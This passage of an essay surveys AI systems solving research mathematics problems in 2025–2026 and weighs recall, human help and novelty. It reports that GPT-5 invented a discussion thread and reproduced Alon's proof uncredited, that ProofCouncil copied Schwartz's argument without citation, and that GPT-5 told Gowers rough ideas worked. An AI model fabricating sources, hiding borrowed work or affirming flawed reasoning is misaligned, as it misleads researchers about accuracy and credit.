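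He added that OpenAI's internal models had derived 1.75/*L* from the question alone after thinking for a few hours. This is harder to assess because the theorem was public by then, and he did not say when those models' training data ended.

### The proof that was Alon's

In the same collection, the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe an experience that began much better but ended worse. They had been curious for years about a question on error-correcting codes. The question concerns strings that record which pairs of *n* points are joined, with a 1 for each joined pair and a 0 for every other pair. In a clique, the points in one group are all joined to one another and no other pairs are joined. A parity check selects some of the pairs and rejects any string with an odd number of 1s among them. They wanted to know how many checks it takes to reject every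 clique of two or more points.

About *n* checks chosen at random are enough. Each one has an even chance of rejecting any given clique, so the probability that *n* of them all miss it is 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, and there are fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> cliques. GPT-5 found this argument immediately but then wrongly insisted that the bound could not be improved. It also invented a thread on a question-and-answer site in which one of the two researchers asked the question and received the answer *n*.

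When challenged, GPT-5 produced an elegant and correct proof that at least ⌊*n*/2⌋ checks are necessary (half of *n*, rounded down). The proof represents a group of points by giving each point a variable that equals 1 if the point is in the group and 0 otherwise. The number of a check's pairs that lie inside the group is then a sum of products of two variables, so "the group passes this check" is a quadratic equation in arithmetic modulo 2. A linear equation also requires the group to have an even number of members, which rules out single points. By the Chevalley–Warning theorem, the number of solutions is even if there are more variables than the sum of the equations' degrees. The empty group is always a solution, so there must be another. With *r* checks the degrees add up to 2*r* + 1, so whenever *n* is larger than that, some group of two or more points passes every check.

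Guruswami and Gopalan then found, without GPT-5, a construction that needs exactly ⌊*n*/2⌋ checks. This completed the answer, and GPT-5 had apparently produced half of it. But Noga Alon's *Graph-codes* (2023) had given the same answer nearly three years earlier, and GPT-5's half of the proof was identical to Alon's. After learning this, they asked GPT-5 Pro afresh whether it knew anything about the question, and it named Alon's paper.

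They concluded that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source. They are probably right, but GPT-5's behaviour doesn't look much like recitation. It began with false claims, and one of its wrong arguments already contained the idea of using quadratic equations. On other attempts, it set up the right equations but derived only weaker results from them. Perhaps it had retained the paper's main idea and had to rebuild the rest.

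Guruswami and Gopalan had themselves rediscovered the other half of Alon's theorem, by a different proof. Nobody would accuse them of copying it, and they could say that they hadn't seen the paper. The same statement from GPT-5 would have been less credible, because its output had just included a made-up discussion thread.

### Research questions with unpublished answers

Both cases fit on a scale that Terence Tao described in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), based on his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians that July. Adamczewski and Bloom quote him on a problem's "degree of contamination" by earlier literature. In the most contaminated cases, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. In much less contaminated cases, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. The clique proof probably belongs near the most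 contaminated end and the step-size proof much nearer the other, though it can be difficult to decide where a solution falls.

Asking questions whose answers nobody has published is a more reliable way to rule out recall. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) did this in February in *First Proof*, with ten questions from their own research. The eleven mathematicians had solved each one with a proof of at most five pages and had kept the questions and answers off the internet. They posted the questions, let anyone try them for about a week while the answers stayed encrypted, and released the answers on 13 February. A system that succeeds has still only rediscovered something the mathematicians already know, so the test concerns Boden's psychological novelty and can't establish historical novelty.

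This pilot had no enforced rules and no official grades. OpenAI ran an unreleased model, still in training, on all ten questions. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least five of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. The company had also thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis. Its researchers had sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI admitted that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be. This help makes it harder to tell how much the model did alone, but it matters less for whether the model recalled the proofs, since OpenAI's staff had no published answers to pass on.

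Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the second round themselves in June and reported it in *First Proof Second Batch*. They tested four systems on ten new problems, allowing 24 hours for the whole set and no human interaction. About 30 specialists graded the anonymous solutions as journal referees would, with two or three referees for each.

The organizers also tried to screen out problems closely related to known results. The contributors tested their candidate problems on several models, under an arrangement that stopped the companies from keeping the data. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published theorem, and another because a model's search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

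Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, got six or seven correct and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got four or five. The scores are ranges because some proofs had flaws that were borderline between small and serious. ProofCouncil is academic software built around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro that could also query models from Google and Anthropic.

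Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The problems themselves were absent from the training data, but some closely related material was not, as problem 2 showed. Richard Schwartz, who contributed it, had recently proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. The new problem replaces the paper with a surface made of triangles, whose edges must stretch or shrink in certain ways. Schwartz worded it so that a system could not just quote his theorem, but would have to find its own proof or recognize that his paper was relevant and translate the argument. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own.

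Three of the four systems solved the problem, and all three translated Schwartz's argument. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, including his own terminology and labels for points, without citing it. Another system cited two older works on Möbius bands but not Schwartz's. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that this would have counted as plagiarism from a human author. All three solutions still passed, because the rules did not allow referees to fail a correct proof over its citations.

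Translating a proof into a setting where its original assumptions fail takes some mathematical skill, but Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew his solution to manage it fairly quickly. He thought someone without that solution might work on the problem for years. The three passes therefore show much less than they would have if his paper had not existed. The second half of ProofCouncil's solution, a construction from six triangles, surprised the referees more.

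On problem 3, by contrast, ProofCouncil would have done better if it had remembered more. In this problem, the members of a committee have voting weights that add up to 1, and each member attends independently with probability *p*. The task is to find the values of *p* for which the total weight present is at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, had noticed a link to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old and concerns how many groups of *k* numbers from a list have a sum of zero or more. They used a published partial result on that conjecture to settle the question for every *p* up to 10<sup>−46</sup>.

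ProofCouncil's solution is better evidence of derivation than a cleaner one would have been. It is built around a criterion that is an instance of the same conjecture, apart from a trivial change of scale, but ProofCouncil didn't recognize the conjecture and so missed the published result. It proved the inequality only for *p* = 1/*k*, where *k* is any positive whole number, and for *p* = 2/*k*, where *k* is at least 6. An earlier paper had dealt with 1/*k*, but the 2/*k* family appears to be new.

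The third round, in October, had another ten problems, with human proofs of up to 12 pages. ProofCouncil, by then built on newer models, solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to First Proof (2026). Both scores were two higher than in June, but the problems and the scoring had changed. For that reason, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate. The new scoring gave negative marks for wrong proofs, to discourage systems from submitting them. Anthropic's entry, Siege, gave no answer to five problems and got three of the other five right. Humanize, the only entry built on an openly available model, solved none.

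Both leading systems and a third had web search switched on, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The answers were not online, but useful related results may have been. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Citations are the easiest way for a reader to see which parts of a proof are borrowed.

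### Sixty-eight conjectures chosen in advance

A test for historical novelty needs questions that nobody has answered, so it has no answer key. FrontierMath: Open Problems, an earlier benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this difficulty because it uses problems whose solutions are objects that a program can check. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom instead asked for a formal proof in Lean, which works for many more kinds of question.

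Adamczewski and Bloom designed their study around complaints in Tao's lecture about the evidence from AI companies. Tao said that only successes become public, that companies often leave out how much computing they used and how many attempts they made, and that it is unclear how much people helped or how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom added that nobody was systematically comparing different models on the same problems.

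Fixing the problems and the budget in advance answers every complaint except contamination, for which the test relied on open problems. In August 2026, Bloom went through the 652 problems still open on his site and picked 65 of the hardest and most interesting, which became 68 conjectures in Lean. Each of five models had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. The models had no internet connection but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

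A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model could find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean.

One of the two successes was problem 126, which concerns the number of primes that divide at least one of the sums formed by adding *n* different whole numbers in pairs. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in their first joint paper that this number is always at least a constant times log *n*. Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster than log *n*, and GPT-6 Astra proved that it is at least a constant times √*n*.

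The other was problem 74, about infinite networks of points joined by lines. In these networks, any *n* points can be split into two groups with no lines inside either group, after deleting at most *f*(*n*) of the lines between the points. Here *f* grows without limit, but perhaps extremely slowly. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slowly *f* grew, some such network would need infinitely many colours to give joined points different colours. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that three colours always suffice if *f* grows slowly enough.

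Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, often with a larger budget, and it resolved three more problems. One was problem 1, which dates from 1931. It asks how large the biggest member of a set of *n* whole numbers must be if all the set's subsets have different sums. The powers of two from 1 to 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> are such a set, and Erdős conjectured that the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes. It had also done so during the main run, but that attempt cost $405, which was over the limit.

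All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main run. Much of the extra effort went into the 63 remaining conjectures. GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of them and resolved none.

The proofs of problem 126 are the best evidence that the five solutions were not remembered. GPT-6 Astra proved the conjecture in all four of its attempts, and on Bloom's first inspection the four proofs contained three distinct arguments. The arguments also differ in strength, showing that the number of primes grows at least as fast as *n*<sup>1/8</sup>, *n*<sup>1/3</sup> and *n*<sup>1/2</sup>. A model reproducing a stored proof would be unlikely to produce three different arguments. The six solutions to problem 74 also seem to contain three arguments, though the two solutions to problem 1 are essentially the same.

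The solution to problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is perhaps the most open to suspicion because it is so short. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture says that any network of *n* points with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines contains every tree with *k* points, as long as *n* is at least *k*. For each possible ordering of the points, GPT-6 Astra counted the points joined to the first one. In a network with *m* lines, these counts add up to 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. An inductive argument shows that if some tree with *k* points is missing, the total can be at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Dividing both by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2, so a network with more lines than that must contain every tree with *k* points.

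Simple solutions to obscure Erdős problems often went unnoticed, but mathematicians worked on the Erdős–Sós conjecture for six decades and published proofs of many special cases. A half-page proof of the full conjecture would have made those papers pointless, and it is hard to believe that all their authors and referees missed it.

Each proof a model finds makes the test slightly weaker, because later models may be trained on that proof. The five proofs are now public, so Adamczewski and Bloom suggest excluding any conjecture resolved before a model's training data ends and comparing models on the rest.

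## How much of a result was the machine's own

Once Adamczewski and Bloom had started a run, nobody helped the models, so any ideas in the proofs came from the model or from something it had read. Earlier results have more mixed origins. In some, a model only checks a person's idea or fills in the details, while in others it supplies the step that makes the proof work and people do the rest. In an autonomous result, the model supplies the whole mathematical argument, and people only pose the problem and check the answer. Altman's phrase "figure out" best describes an autonomous result, though supplying a decisive step might be enough.

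### OpenAI's claim of four new results

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, which Bubeck and colleagues published on 20 November 2025, has four chapters. The first covers rediscoveries, such as the step-size experiment, and the second covers literature searches, such as the October search of Bloom's site. In the third, scientists describe working alongside GPT-5. The fourth presents new results, including four in mathematics that Bubeck and colleagues call "modest in scope but profound in implication".

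Seven of the 14 named authors list an affiliation with OpenAI, which sells access to the model. OpenAI staff wrote or co-wrote the sections on three of the four mathematical results. The collection does make it fairly easy to see who did what, because it reproduces many of the prompts and links to several full conversations. It also reports failures, including a few Erdős problems on which a version of GPT-5 with extra software for mathematical research made no progress. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke observed that models often miss "obvious" examples that rule out an approach. They thought this unsurprising, since mathematicians seldom write down why an approach fails.

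### Problem 848

A number is squarefree if no prime divides it twice, so 30 is squarefree and 18 is not. Problem 848 concerns sets of whole numbers up to *N* in which *ab* + 1 is never squarefree for any members *a* and *b*, even when *a* and *b* are the same. One such set contains the numbers that leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25. It works because 7 × 7 + 1 is 50, a multiple of 25. A remainder of 18 also works. Either set contains 1/25, or 0.04, of all whole numbers, and the problem is to show that no such set is larger when *N* is large.

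Users of Bloom's site had already made some progress by taking *a* and *b* to be the same number. The square of some prime must then divide *a*² + 1. This is possible only for primes that are one more than a multiple of four (5, 13, 17 and so on), and the square of each such prime *p* divides *a*² + 1 for a fraction 2/*p*² of all whole numbers *a*. Together, these fractions limit the set to at most about 0.105 of the whole numbers. Numbers with remainder 7 or 18 account for 0.08 of that, and the rest account for about 0.025.

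Sawhney asked GPT-5 Pro to improve the bound. In his prompt, he drew on a comment by another user, Stijn Cambie, and suggested that a "stability-style analysis" might lead to a full proof. After 21 minutes, the model produced an approach that uses one unexpected member of the set to restrict all the others. Suppose the set contains a number *b* whose remainder is neither 7 nor 18. Then for any member *a* with remainder 7 or 18, *ab* + 1 is not a multiple of 25, so the square of some other prime must divide it. That happens for only about 37% of such numbers, which reduces the 0.08 to 0.0294 and the overall limit to about 0.0546.

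GPT-5's attempt to extend this contained numerous errors. The eventual proof also uses the fact that if *b* is even, *ab* + 1 is odd, so 4 cannot divide it either. This reduces the 0.0294 to 0.0125 and the overall limit to 0.0377, which is below 0.04. A set as large as the conjectured best one therefore has no even members outside the two remainders. Similar arguments rule out odd ones and sets that mix the two remainders.

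Bubeck and colleagues describe GPT-5's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics", which seems accurate. The model nearly halved the bound, and the rest of the proof uses its idea throughout. But its prompt had already specified the kind of argument to look for, and people had to make the idea work. Sawhney wrote up the solution under his own name, in *On A ⊆ [N] such that ab+1 is never squarefree*, and credited Cambie and two other users, Wouter van Doorn and Weisenberg, with substantial progress. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 848* links to a formal proof of the result for large *N*.

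### Online algorithms, trees and networks

Christian Coester, a computer scientist at Oxford, used GPT-5 on a problem called convex body chasing. A player stands at a point while convex regions (ones without dents or holes) appear one at a time. The player has to move into each region before seeing the next and wants to travel as little as possible. The measure of a strategy is its competitive ratio, which is the worst-case ratio of the player's distance to the shortest distance possible with advance knowledge of every region.

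When each region lies inside the one before, a natural strategy is to always go to the point of the current region nearest the start. Coester asked GPT-5 whether a player doing this inside a disc of radius 1 would ever travel more than π/2. In a single response, the model constructed regions that make the player zigzag across a line at angles that shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum of those angles is infinite, so the distance has no limit, but the sum of their squares is finite, which keeps the player inside the disc. A player who knew the regions in advance would travel a distance of at most 1. One of GPT-5's justifications was wrong, but Coester replaced it with a one-line argument. Coester was not sure of being able to find the construction without the model.

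GPT-5 did less of the work on Coester's other question, how well any strategy can do. Coester planned to show that no competitive ratio in the plane can be below π/2, or about 1.571. The best earlier lower bound was 1.5358. In Coester's construction, a line rotates around a pivot and switches to a new pivot when the player crosses a certain curve, but infinitely many switches might happen at the same instant. GPT-5 suggested delaying each switch until the player was a small distance past the curve, which was much simpler than the repair Coester had in mind.

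Coester then wanted a bound for *d* dimensions and was trying to reach it through the three-dimensional case. GPT-5 instead proposed dividing the space into as many separate planes as possible and applying the two-dimensional result to each in turn. This raises the lower bound from √*d*, which dates from 1993, to about 1.11√*d*. Coester again had to correct the details.

Credit for the result in the plane is hard to divide precisely. The number π/2 appeared, unexplained, in the preview of GPT-5's reasoning before Coester had thought of it. Coester thinks seeing it there may have helped inspire the plan.

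Sébastien Bubeck, Sellke and Steven Yin, all of OpenAI, left much more to the model in the other two projects. One concerns trees, the loop-free networks of the Erdős–Sós conjecture. Five connected points in a tree can form a star, a path or a Y shape. Let *S*, *P* and *Y* be the numbers of each in a given tree. A 2016 paper that Bubeck co-wrote proved that *Y* is never more than 9*S* + *P* + 6, but left open whether 29*Y* is never more than 42*P* + 144*S* plus some constant.

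Researchers ran GPT-5 inside extra research software, without web search, and asked it to prove an inequality that had already been proved in 2016. Its proof took a page and a half, whereas the 2016 proof took four pages of calculation. The researchers then gave it that new proof and asked it to prove or disprove an open inequality, which it proved with a constant of 504. They discarded a few incorrect proofs and edited the final ones for clarity. The result was autonomous, although a person had the idea of using the known case as a warm-up.

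The remaining project took up an open problem from a 2012 conference on learning theory. A network grows one point at a time, and each point has a hidden label, which is either 1 or some number *w*. A new point is more likely to attach to an existing point whose neighbours have high labels. The question is whether one can work out *w* from a single snapshot of a large network without seeing the labels. GPT-5 decided to look at the leaves, the points with only one neighbour. It showed that the share of leaves settles down to

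3(*w* + 1)² / (2(*w* + 2)(2*w* + 1))

This rises steadily from 2/3 when *w* is 1 towards 3/4 as *w* grows, so counting the leaves reveals *w*.

Leaves were a good choice, because the same approach fails in a closely related model of growing networks. But GPT-5 left out some routine details and made several false starts when asked for them, so Bubeck, Sellke and Yin supplied a tidier argument. The original problem also included the question of how quickly the estimate improves as the network grows. The three believe the method can answer this but did not pursue it.

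These two results are the best evidence in the collection that GPT-5 could produce a complete argument. They are harder for outsiders to check than Coester's, because they depended on the extra software. The tree problem was the first that the three had tried outside the Erdős list, and the network problem was the first they had tried from that conference, so these do not seem to be rare successes picked from many failures.

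### Gowers's rule for joint authorship

In his section of the same collection, Timothy Gowers gives a rule for deciding when a supervisor's help to a PhD student merits joint authorship. The supervisor must have struggled with the problem and come up with an idea that took more than standard expertise. A useful idea that comes up in discussion isn't enough if it simply comes more naturally to the supervisor than to the student.

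In late 2025, Gowers judged that models could serve as a knowledgeable supervisor but had not, at least with him, done enough to merit joint authorship. GPT-5 had once given him a proof in 22 seconds, using a lemma he had never heard of, and he estimated that this saved him one to three hours. It also quickly showed him why several of his ideas for constructing a certain kind of network would fail. But when he gave it a rougher idea for a proof, it tended to respond that the idea worked and then write out details that were wrong.

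The part of the rule about struggling is hard to apply to a program that answers in minutes, but the part about expertise still makes sense. By that standard, GPT-5's step in problem 848 is borderline, since Sawhney had asked for that kind of argument. The zigzag construction has a better claim to being the machine's own, because Coester, who knew the field well, had looked for an easy argument against the strategy and had not found one.

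### Problem 728

By January 2026, people without research posts were getting complete arguments from models that anyone could pay to use. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer. So they learned to help it without adding any mathematics, by what Barreto described to Quanta Magazine as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is".

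Problem 728 comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős and three co-authors. The problem is to find how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Without further conditions this is too easy, because the gap can be enormous if *a* and *b* are very large. The paper did not make clear what Erdős had intended.

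On 4 January, Barreto announced a proof of one version. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, recounts what happened next. Users of Bloom's site discussed what the question ought to be and decided that Barreto's proof was only a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had settled on, and it produced a new argument. Aristotle, a system made by the startup Harmonic, turned that argument into a formal proof in Lean by 6 January. Aristotle also fixed some minor errors, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. The proof shows that the gap can be as large a multiple of log *n* as one likes, even if *a* and *b* both stay well below *n*.

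In the argument, *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*, so *k* is the gap. The aim is to find *m* for which (*m* + *k*)!/(*m*!*k*!) divides (2*m*)!/(*m*!*m*!), which can be checked one prime at a time. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime *p* divides (2*m*)!/(*m*!*m*!) is the number of carries when adding *m* to itself in base *p*. For example, 3 is 11 in binary, and doubling it produces two carries, so 6!/(3!3!) = 20 is divisible by 2 exactly twice.

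The prime *p* divides (*m* + *k*)!/(*m*!*k*!) no more times than it divides one of the numbers from *m* + 1 to *m* + *k*. So it is enough to find an *m* that produces plenty of carries in every base and is not closely followed by a multiple of an unusually high power of a prime. For primes above 2*k*, there are always enough carries. For smaller primes, a typical *m* has many digits large enough to force a carry, and multiples of very high powers are rare. A count of the unsuitable numbers between *M* and 2*M*, for a large *M*, shows that there are too few to fill the range, so at least one *m* in it is suitable.

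Barreto said that no person's mathematical observation had gone into the second attempt, and Terence Tao vouched for this. Some users had at first thought otherwise. Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on the first attempt. That seems right, because the whole argument came from GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle. However, people had to work out what the question was, and Tao thought the faulty wording helped explain why so little had been written about the problem.

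Carl Pomerance, whose 2015 paper had used similar methods, heard about the proof from users of the site. On 11 January, he replied that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his own argument and adding a lemma, which was identical to one in the machine's proof. He soon wrote this up, with a slightly stronger conclusion than Sothanaphan's general version of the AI argument. GPT-5.2 Pro found its proof first, but an expert needed only a few days to get a similar result once someone asked him.

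### The most unambiguous case

Later that month, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281, a number theory question that Erdős and Graham posed in 1980. Tao called the solution "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open mathematical problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

A user called KoishiChan soon found that an old theorem by the mathematician Rogers led quickly to a solution. Hardly anyone had cited the theorem, and it does not seem to have been available online. The model's proof was quite different from this solution, and Tao had already said that it differed from the earlier arguments he knew. GPT-5.2 Pro could therefore no longer be credited with the first solution, but there was little reason to think that it had copied the argument.

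### Tao's trade-off

After these and other cases, Tao noticed that the more of the work AI had done, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. Fully autonomous solutions, at one extreme, were short and mostly followed a standard technique. Cases in which AI had improved or adapted an existing solution came next. Problems 729 and 401, which AI solved within a week of 728, are close to this kind, since small changes to the 728 argument settled both. Moderately complicated and novel solutions came from people working with AI tools that supplied crucial calculations or key steps, as in problem 848. At the other extreme, people did the mathematics in difficult research papers and used AI for code, references or pictures.

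According to The Decoder, Tao thought the trade-off partly reflected which problems people gave to models, as well as what the models could do. Running a model on hundreds of obscure problems costs little, and some of those problems are easy because nobody has seriously tried them. A mathematician who spends weeks working with a model will usually pick something harder. Tao estimated that 1–2% of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal help.

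The pattern continued for a few months. In May, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that AI systems were "still mostly rehashing techniques" from the literature, including in some of Price and Barreto's earlier solutions.

Price got the solution to Problem 1196 from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the problem had eluded some prominent mathematicians, and the method seemed completely new for problems of its kind. The idea very probably wasn't Price's, since he says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets. He and Barreto later wrote a paper on the problem with Tao and other mathematicians.

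OpenAI's result on the unit distance problem, which an internal model found in May, was a much clearer exception. Six months earlier, Gowers had not thought a model deserved joint authorship, but he said he would have recommended this paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". In the summer, GPT-6 Astra settled the Erdős–Sós conjecture and four other hard problems with no human help. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released in October solved many of the 68 conjectures they had chosen for difficulty and interest.

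By the end of the year, then, the trade-off no longer held as a general rule. GPT-6 Astra failed on most of the 68 conjectures when it worked alone within a fixed budget, but this is not evidence for the trade-off. Such evidence would have to show that people working with the same model could solve harder problems than it solved alone, and Adamczewski and Bloom did not test this.

Van Doorn, one of the users whose comments led to the solution of problem 848, told Quanta Magazine that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI", because the ideas in them were not his. He still writes the final proofs himself and says they are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's.

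## Known techniques and new ideas

Even when a model supplies a whole argument, as GPT-5.2 Pro did for problem 728, the argument may contain no new idea. A language model is trained on much of published mathematics and can try far more pairings of technique and problem than any person can. Some will work and give new theorems. A critic can still say that the ideas in those theorems belong to the people who invented the techniques, and that the model found only that the techniques applied to the problems.

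A critic can raise this objection and still accept nearly everything else, including that nobody knew the result, that the model didn't remember it and that nobody helped the model. So a better literature search or a cleaner experiment can't answer it.

Margaret Boden's *The Creative Mind*, the source of the distinction between psychological and historical novelty, also separates three kinds of creativity. Combining means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Exploring means working within an established style of thought to find out what its rules allow, as a chess player does with a new opening. Transforming means changing one of the rules so that people can think things they could not have thought before. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and arrived at new geometries.

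If combining and exploring don't count as having ideas, a model has to transform something to meet the objection. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) gives the example of Andrew Wiles, who developed numerous new tools to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles would probably meet that standard, but most mathematicians would not. An ordinary research paper adapts a method from other papers, and reviewers don't usually conclude that its authors had no ideas.

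A more modest version of the objection is that a combination of known techniques can be a new idea, but the combinations AI finds are easy, and people missed them only for lack of time or breadth of knowledge. This version is easier to test, because experts can read a finished proof and estimate how hard it would have been to think of.

### Problem 1196 and the road not taken since 1935

A primitive set, such as the primes, is a collection of whole numbers in which no member divides another. To measure such a set, mathematicians give each member *a* the weight 1/(*a* log *a*) and add up the weights. The total for the primes is about 1.6366, the largest possible for any primitive set other than the number 1 alone.

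Problem 1196 is about sets that contain only large numbers. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that if every member is at least *x*, the total can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. The 1 can't be replaced by a smaller number, because the numbers with exactly *k* prime factors form a primitive set whose total approaches 1 as *k* grows. The best bound before 2026 was about 1.399, which Jared Lichtman of Stanford University had proved. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), which Lichtman co-authored, gives this history along with the new proof.

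Earlier work built on an approach that Erdős introduced in 1935. In hindsight, Alexeev and colleagues interpret much of it as using a procedure that repeatedly divides a number by its largest prime factor, so that 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. This procedure is a poor fit for problem 1196 because it suits a looser kind of primitive set, for which the conjectured limit of 1 is too low by a factor of about 1.78.

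GPT-5.4 Pro instead used the von Mangoldt function, Λ, a standard tool in the study of primes. Λ(*q*) is log *p* if *q* is a power of a prime *p*, and zero otherwise. The values of Λ(*q*) for all the divisors *q* of a number *n* add up to log *n*. For 12, the divisors 2 and 4 each contribute log 2 and the divisor 3 contributes log 3, which makes log 12. The fractions Λ(*q*)/log *n* therefore add up to 1, so they can be used as the probabilities of dividing *n* by each *q*. From 12, the probability of moving to 6 is about 28%, to 3 about 28%, and to 4 about 44%.

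One version of the proof treats the weights as a fluid. Each number *n* sends its whole weight, 1/(*n* log *n*), to smaller numbers in these proportions, and a short calculation shows that it receives almost exactly the same amount from its multiples. Now take a primitive set whose members are all at least *x*, and form a collection from these members and all their divisors that are at least *x*. Since no member divides another, everything a member receives comes from outside the collection. The flow into the collection is therefore at least the set's total weight, apart from a small error. Fluid can leave the collection only by dropping below *x*, and the total flow across *x*, from all numbers above it, is about 1. Since the flow in must equal the flow out, up to a small error, the set's total weight is at most about 1. The errors add up to at most a constant divided by log *x*.

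The model's own proof took less than a page. Erdős used to talk of "The Book", in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. According to Physics World, Lichtman wrote on X, "I would say this is a Book Proof of the result." The praise means more because the proof had beaten Lichtman's own bound. A short proof is also easier to check, and this one makes it fairly clear where the number 1 comes from.

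Both ingredients of the proof were in print by the year of the conjecture. The identity for log *n* is in textbooks, and Alexeev and colleagues describe their arguments as generalizing David Lubell's 1966 proof of a theorem about collections of sets in which none contains another. The proof therefore looks like a combination of known ideas. But specialists had started with the same step for 90 years, and the model did not. That comes close to changing a rule in Boden's sense, even if the rule was only a habit.

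The method also worked on other problems. Another unaided run of GPT-5.4 Pro proved a second conjecture by the same three mathematicians, problem 1217. With varying amounts of help from AI, Alexeev and colleagues used the method to give a shorter proof of Erdős's main conjecture on primitive sets, which Lichtman had already proved, and to settle a corrected version of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin that specialists had hoped would unify the subject. People worked out how to adapt the chains to each problem, so the general method is partly a human achievement. But it began with the model's proof, and Alexeev and colleagues think researchers had overlooked it since 1935.

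### The unit distance counterexample

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points evenly spaced along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. By rescaling the grid, Erdős reached *n*<sup>1+*C*/log log *n*</sup> for a constant *C*. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that this was true of every arrangement, and he eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best upper bound on the number of pairs, from 1984, is a constant times *n*<sup>4/3</sup>.

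OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The company said the model was a general-purpose reasoning model that it had been testing on a collection of Erdős problems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, contains a simpler version of the proof and separate comments from each of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper.

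In Erdős's grid, a step of 1 across and 8 up is exactly as long as a step of 4 across and 7 up, because 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² both equal 65. Changing the signs and order of these numbers gives 16 steps of this length. Shrinking the grid until the steps have length 1 gives every point not near the edge 16 partners. The steps come from the factors of 65 in the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 5 factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 as (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*), and different choices of one factor from each pair give different steps. Every further prime that is one more than a multiple of four doubles the number of steps. But each new prime is larger than the last, so the steps get longer and the grid has to grow to contain them, which cancels nearly all of the gain.

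The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field extends the ordinary fractions with solutions of polynomial equations, such as √5, and its degree measures the size of the extension. In a suitable field of high degree, a single prime breaks into as many factors as the degree. Not every combination of these factors corresponds to an actual number, but the combinations fall into a limited number of classes, so the largest class must contain many of them. Comparing the members of that class produces many numbers with absolute value 1. Adding one of these numbers to a point moves it by exactly distance 1. The simplified proof gets all of these moves from the prime 101.

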